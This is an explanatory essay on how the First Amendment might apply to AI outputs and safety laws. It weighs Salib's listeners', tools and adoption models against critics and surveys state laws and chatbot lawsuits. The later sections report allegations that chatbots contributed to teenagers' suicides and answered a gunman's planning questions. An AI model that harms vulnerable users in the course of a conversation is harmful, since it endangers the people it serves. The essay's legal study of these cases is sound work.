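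*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) offers little support to either side. The Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and accepted the government's concern about China collecting data on Americans. Salib could point out that the Court did not apply strict scrutiny even though the app had millions of willing users. But the Court treated the law as content-neutral, which a ban on particular AI outputs would not be. Many of those users were also American speakers, so the case did not test listeners' rights alone.

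### AI as a tool for speech

Salib's second model treats outputs as tools, which fits cases where someone uses AI to correct an essay's grammar or suggest an outline. He also imagines a performance artist who, for a month, speaks only the words an AI feeds her through an earpiece, as a comment on technology's control over people. She uses the system as a medium, as a painter uses paint, even though the words do not express her thoughts.

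Laws on tools and mediums of speech generally face intermediate scrutiny. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on destroying draft cards, though the defendant had burned his to protest a war. In *Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984), the case behind Salib's example of the protest campsite, it upheld a ban on sleeping in certain parks. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government need not choose the least restrictive rule, but it must leave people ample other ways to communicate.

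Neither ban depended on what anyone was saying. For laws that do refer to content, Salib relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Court upheld a zoning rule that confined adult cinemas to certain parts of a city. Officials had to know what a cinema showed to apply the rule, but the city's stated aim was to prevent crime, not to suppress the films' ideas. Salib thinks limits on dangerous outputs can be justified in the same way. The comparison is strained because the city was worried about crime around the cinemas, whereas a weapon recipe causes harm when someone reads and follows it.

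Volokh supports his comparison of AI with cameras by citing federal appeals court rulings that recognise a right to record police in public. He adds that "the press" in the First Amendment refers to a technology, the printing press, and that the Supreme Court has since protected film, cable television and the internet.

These examples show that the First Amendment covers tools for speech, but not how strongly it protects them. The cable television example supports Salib as much as it supports Volokh, because the Court applied only intermediate scrutiny in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) to rules about which channels cable companies must carry. Volokh's comparison is stronger against a law that bans using a tool only for one disfavoured message. For example, few judges would treat a ban on filming police misconduct as a routine rule about cameras.

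### Adopting an AI's words

If a user asks a chatbot for a political slogan, reads it and posts it, the post is the user's speech. Salib calls this adoption. He argues that limiting what the model may generate does not restrict that speech, and he compares such limits to the law on leaks. A ban on printing leaked secrets restricts a newspaper's speech, but punishing the leaker only deprives the paper of something it would have liked to print. Similarly, a law could keep a model off the market because it produced the formula for a new chemical weapon, without forbidding the company to post that formula on its website. Salib thinks a separate, narrow ban on publishing the most dangerous outputs would probably be constitutional too.

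Salib also considers a harder case, joint writing, in which a researcher gives an AI part of a paper and asks it to write a missing section. The new text becomes her speech when she puts it in her draft. It is not her speech before then, because a co-author is supposed to contribute something she has not already said, and she may reject it.

This account works well if she reads the section and decides whether to use it. It works less well if her word processor finishes her sentences as she types, because she might accept a hundred suggestions in an afternoon with a keystroke each. If a law blocked completions that criticised the government, she could still type the criticism, but the software's suggestions would steer her away from it. That law should fail under Salib's tools model, since intermediate scrutiny requires an interest unrelated to suppressing speech. The model would give less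 help to a historian of chemical warfare whose software refused to finish a paragraph because of a genuine safety rule. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that human speech amplified through a language model keeps its protection. Salib can agree about the historian's finished chapter, but not about the suggestions the software withheld.

Crawford proposes a different way to sort mixed work, borrowed from copyright. The United States Copyright Office asks how much a person contributed creatively, and how predictably the output followed from that person's choices. Crawford would use the same questions to decide whether an output has a human speaker, and she works through four cases. The last column of the table applies Salib's idea of adoption to these cases, which he does not discuss himself.

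| Case | Crawford's test | Salib's adoption rule, as it would probably apply |
|---|---|---|
| A journalist drafts an opinion piece and has an AI tighten the prose | She is the speaker | The published piece is her speech |
| An artist tries hundreds of prompts, then selects and arranges the results | Only the selection and arrangement count | The whole published work is the artist's speech |
| A campaign worker's AI agents write and post thousands of messages by themselves | No human speaker | No human speaker, unless a general instruction counts as adoption |
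| A website publishes hundreds of AI articles a day with nominal human review | Presumably no speaker, unless the reviewers made real editorial choices | Depends on whether a person chose to publish each article |

The artist's case shows a problem with borrowing from copyright. Copyright rewards people for creating work, but free speech law also protects people who repeat other people's work. A protester who carries a sign with an AI-written slogan may have no copyright in the words but is plainly speaking. Crawford's test is better suited to messages that a machine posted without anyone reading them first.

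### Who has to prove that the words are human?

Branum, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objects that readers can rarely tell from a text whether a person wrote or adopted it. She imagines a state that requires labels on machine-generated election advocacy but exempts advocacy that a person wrote or adopted. In this scenario, a campaign volunteer told an AI agent weeks ago to promote a candidate, and the agent now writes and posts messages without further help. Whether a message needs a label depends on whether the volunteer's earlier instruction counts as adoption, and on who has to prove it.

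No available tool can establish who stands behind the words in a text. Branum recalls that OpenAI withdrew its own detector of AI text in 2023 because it was inaccurate, and that such detectors disproportionately misclassify the work of non-native English writers. A file's recorded history may show that someone used an AI tool, but not whose words they are. World, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans irises to certify that people are human, but a certified human can still post text that a model wrote.

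Branum fears that governments and platforms would settle for checking that a real person is present, which would make it harder to remain anonymous. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny to age checks for sexual material because it regarded the burden on adults as incidental. She warns that a state could likewise defend identity checks for everyone who posts on social media as incidental to regulating machine text.

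Branum directs her objection at Salib, among others, but it applies to him only in part. The laws he wants would test known companies' models, and she accepts that a law about a known chatbot provider need not settle whether an anonymous writer is human. He would also protect anyone who adopts an output by posting it. But a legislature could use his conclusion to justify a rule about posts, and his account of adoption includes no burden of proof.

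Crawford would presume that a person is a speaker if they produce chat logs, prompts or drafts that show a meaningful contribution, and the other side would then have to rebut that presumption. This would help a writer who keeps records and is willing to hand them over, but an anonymous critic of the government might have to give up anonymity to claim the protection. Requiring the government to prove that nobody had adopted a post would be safer for such a critic, although some purely automated posts would then escape regulation.

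## Would AI safety laws survive in court?

Suppose a state forbids developers to release any model that, in testing, gives material help with making chemical weapons. Instructions for the nerve agent VX would trigger the ban, and so would instructions for tear gas, to provide the margin of safety Salib wants. The law's chances would depend heavily on which legal test a court applied.

### A ban on releasing a dangerous model

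Under strict scrutiny, the state would have another difficulty with narrow tailoring besides the tear gas rule. A release ban deprives the public of the model's poems, translations and tax advice, so the developer could argue that a filter for questions about nerve agents would be less restrictive. The state would reply that users get around filters. It could also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court applied a demanding standard and upheld a ban on material support for foreign terrorist groups, even for people who wanted to teach the groups peaceful ways to settle disputes. But that ban covered only people who knew of a group's links to terrorism.

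The law would almost certainly fail the *Brandenburg* incitement test, because the state could show neither intent nor imminent harm. But a court might decide that *Brandenburg* does not apply, since the case concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader's speech at a rally, not technical instructions.

The listeners' test would be the easiest to pass because it requires only a legitimate reason that is not a pretext. Salib points out that the statute in *Kleindienst* covered all advocacy of communist doctrine, lawful or not, whereas a chemical weapons rule would not have to mention politics. If a court confined *Kleindienst* to immigration, he would rely on *Pell* and argue that preventing mass poisoning matters at least as much as prison discipline.

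Intermediate scrutiny would be harder to pass, because the law must serve a substantial state interest and fit that interest reasonably well. The interest would clearly be substantial, since the Supreme Court has accepted aims as modest as reducing noise. For the fit, Salib advises legislatures not to restrict chemistry in general, but to target outputs that go beyond education and materially help someone make especially dangerous compounds. This advice conflicts with the safety margin he recommends elsewhere, because tear gas is far less dangerous than VX. A legislature could reduce the conflict by requiring more tests after an answer about tear gas and banning release only if the results are worse.

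The law must also leave people ample other ways to communicate. Salib expects no difficulty, because people would still have word processors, social media and, for almost everything else, the AI systems themselves. This is true of a law that requires filters but less true of one that keeps a whole model off the market, though people could still use other models.

### Model weights

A release ban also restricts the model itself, which a court could protect even if it gave the model's outputs little protection. Some developers publish a model's weights (its parameters) so that anyone can run it. Others keep the weights secret and sell access to the outputs.

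Both issues came up in 2024 over California's SB 1047, a bill covering the largest models. Developers would have had to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extremely hazardous capabilities, such as helping to make mass-casualty biological weapons, or else take precautions against misuse. Salib and two other legal scholars, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein, defended the bill's constitutionality that summer in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, though they disagreed about whether it was good policy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

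The three argue that model weights almost never express anyone's ideas, because no human writes them or can read them. A state may therefore restrict weights because of what they do. They imagine a safety test that no current model can pass, and compare it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even if it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. They would object if regulators rejected safety certifications without reading them, or deliberately set standards that nobody could meet.

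Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, takes the opposite view of weights. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), he argues that a language model encodes human speech that its developers have selected and arranged, much as an editor compiles an anthology. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would give very different results from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. He does not think it matters that the weights are unreadable, since nobody can read the marks on a CD either. He concludes that laws targeting the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny.

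The comparison with a CD is weak, because a CD player plays back what someone recorded, while a language model produces text that nobody recorded. The news channel example is better, and it would count heavily against a law that favoured one channel's outlook. But a chemical weapons test favours neither outlook, since a model trained on either channel's transcripts could pass it.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was speech, but applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted what the program did. A court could treat model weights the same way without deciding whose speech the outputs are. Whether weights are speech matters most to developers who publish them, since a company that sells only access to its model is not trying to communicate the weights to anyone.

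### False and bigoted outputs

Salib is nearly as confident about laws against false outputs, which he expects to "survive with relative ease" as long as lawmakers police factual accuracy and leave opinions alone. He argues that the worry that liability for false statements will also silence true ones disappears when the speaker has no rights, and that readers looking for the truth lose little.

A rule against invented drug doses easily meets that condition, but a rule against false claims about immigration or a political candidate would let officials settle disputed questions for everyone who uses a chatbot. Salib also underestimates what readers could lose if AI companies, like the cautious booksellers in *Smith*, held back correct answers along with false ones.

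Laws against racist and otherwise bigoted outputs are the most vulnerable of the three kinds to a constitutional challenge, because they single out a viewpoint. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that punished "fighting words" (extremely provocative insults) only when they concerned race and a few similar subjects. Salib thinks such a rule might be constitutional for AI outputs under *Kleindienst*, but he is unsure.

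Salib considers the tools model more promising, and cites *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), in which the Court upheld longer sentences for crimes motivated by bias. But the crime in that case was a beating, which is not speech, so the precedent better supports a law against AI systems that reject loan applicants because of their race than a law against chatbots that make racist remarks. He suggests that cautious legislators write broader rules. A law against all threats by AI systems would cover racist threats without singling them out, and a law requiring accurate and fair decisions for everyone would cover racial discrimination.

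### Can a state regulate outputs that are protected speech?

Lyons argues for regulating AI without denying that its outputs are speech. He starts with defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. Salib calls it a myth that such speech is easy to regulate, because the legal tests depend on the speaker's state of mind. Lyons partly concedes this when he notes that a defamation case may raise questions about who the speaker is and whether that person is at fault.

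Some of these difficulties have practical solutions. If a victim warns a company that its chatbot is repeating a false accusation, the company can no longer claim ignorance. A developer that releases a model after watching it explain how to make VX knows the risk it is taking. That might satisfy a test of recklessness, though not *Brandenburg*, which requires intent.

Paradis notes that appeals courts have also given the government considerable leeway to punish instructions for making illegal drugs, evading taxes and committing murder for hire, so he thinks laws against AI-generated instructions of these kinds would have support in existing doctrine. But in the best-known murder manual case, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals, a concession that AI companies are unlikely to make.

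Salib and his co-authors doubted that the First Amendment would block rules like SB 1047's, even if weights or outputs were partly expressive. They pointed out that the Supreme Court has allowed restrictions on speech that is integral to a crime or materially helps foreign terrorists. His thesis therefore looks less necessary for laws confined to the most dangerous capabilities, though it remains important for laws with a wide safety margin.

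The choice of test also matters for laws on less extreme harms. Lyons expects courts to apply strict scrutiny to restrictions on chatbot messages about self-harm or in favour of anorexia, and to strike those restrictions down. Under either of Salib's weaker tests, a carefully written restriction would have a good chance of surviving. Some free speech advocates welcome the stricter test. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that treating AI outputs as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide which outputs AI may give.

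### Laws that states have passed

Unlike the imagined release ban, the main state laws on advanced AI require developers to disclose safety information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require similar frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

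Salib's thesis does little to help defend these laws, because a safety framework or an incident report is a statement by the company rather than an AI output. A developer challenging such a law would argue that the state was compelling the company's speech. Courts review some compelled disclosures leniently, especially when a business must give purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. An incident report may fit that description, but a company's opinion about catastrophic risk is harder to call uncontroversial. Lyons expects many transparency mandates to face intermediate scrutiny.

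Courts have reached different results on social media disclosure laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. But a federal judge dismissed X's challenge to a New York law requiring platforms to disclose how they monitor hate speech and extremism, as Stempel reported in *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s X* (2026).

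A few laws do regulate AI outputs. California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. In 2026 Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which adds realistic intimate body parts to pictures of people, and set penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Minnesota law resembles Salib's preferred approach because it targets the system that makes the images and not only the people who misuse it.

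xAI challenged the Minnesota law as an overbroad, content-based restriction on speech. As AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records, the judge refused in September 2026 to block enforcement, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. The judge found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The decision gives Salib little direct support, since it turned mainly on delay and harm. The fit of the law may yet matter on appeal, and Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) criticises it as not narrowly tailored.

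xAI's suit over Colorado's AI law, in which the company calls its work on Grok expressive, has not produced a ruling on that claim either. The law required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. xAI said this would force Grok to adopt the state's view of fairness. It also objected to the law's disclosure duties as compelled speech, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

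The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, and the court paused enforcement at all parties' request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Colorado then replaced the law in May 2026. The new version takes effect in January 2027, covers only automated systems used for "consequential decisions", and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. Under the court's order, xAI was to ask for an injunction or amend its complaint within 28 days of a new law or new rules, HR Dive reports.

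The narrower Colorado law is probably easier to defend on Salib's reasoning. A system that screens job applicants makes decisions about them, so a rule about those decisions has less to do with anyone's opinions than a rule about what Grok says in conversation.

### Lawsuits over what chatbots told people

Most lawsuits over chatbots seek damages. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company, its founders and Google after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims, relying partly on their users' rights, as Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* describes.

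In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of the case, saying she was "not prepared" to call the chatbot's outputs speech at that stage. The company could still argue the point later with more evidence, so Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) overstates the ruling. FIRE backed an early appeal, but the case settled without a final answer on whether the outputs were speech. Conway's ruling is compatible with Salib's thesis, but neither it nor any of the later rulings described here adopts the thesis.

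Lyons believes the company had the better argument. The mother framed her claims around design, such as missing safeguards for children, but in his view the harm came entirely from what the chatbot said, so strict scrutiny should apply. He relies on *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment barred an emotional distress claim against people who picketed a military funeral with anti-gay signs. The picketers were people expressing their own views, so the comparison assumes that a chatbot's output is also protected speech, which Salib disputes. It also works poorly for design features whose effect does not depend on any particular message, such as a lack of age checks.

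OpenAI faces similar claims in California. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself, sued the company in August 2025. In their complaint, they call his death the "predictable result of deliberate design choices", the Daily Journal reported. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In its answer, the company also says that the claims would restrain protected speech, as Stanger and Schneier note.

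The parents' argument is in tension with Salib's. He says that makers do not direct what their models produce, while the parents say that OpenAI's choices made this kind of conversation predictable. Both can be right, because a company can design a chatbot to keep people talking without wanting to tell them anything in particular. But the more closely plaintiffs tie particular words to the company's decisions, the more easily the company can claim those words as its own expression.

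The Raine case is still far from resolving the question. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate it with other suits and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In July, the court was still planning how to proceed, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, as Swift reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

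A federal case in Florida raises the state-of-mind problem more sharply. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. She alleges that the accused student asked it when the area near the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate (PBS, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known what he planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

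If the court treated ChatGPT's answers as OpenAI's protected speech and applied *Brandenburg*, the company's ignorance of the plan would probably defeat any claim based on those answers. Salib's thesis would remove that obstacle, but the widow would still have to prove that OpenAI owed her husband a duty and that breaching it caused his death. An answer about when a building is busy is harmless in almost every other conversation, so no sensible rule about outputs would forbid it. Her claim about the missing alert depends less on ChatGPT's answers than on OpenAI's failure to act on what the gunman told ChatGPT.

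State governments have found another way to avoid the question of whose speech a chatbot's answers are. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. Their complaints cover harmful answers, but also allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. That allegation concerns the company's own advertising, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so a court could rule on it without deciding whose speech the answers are.
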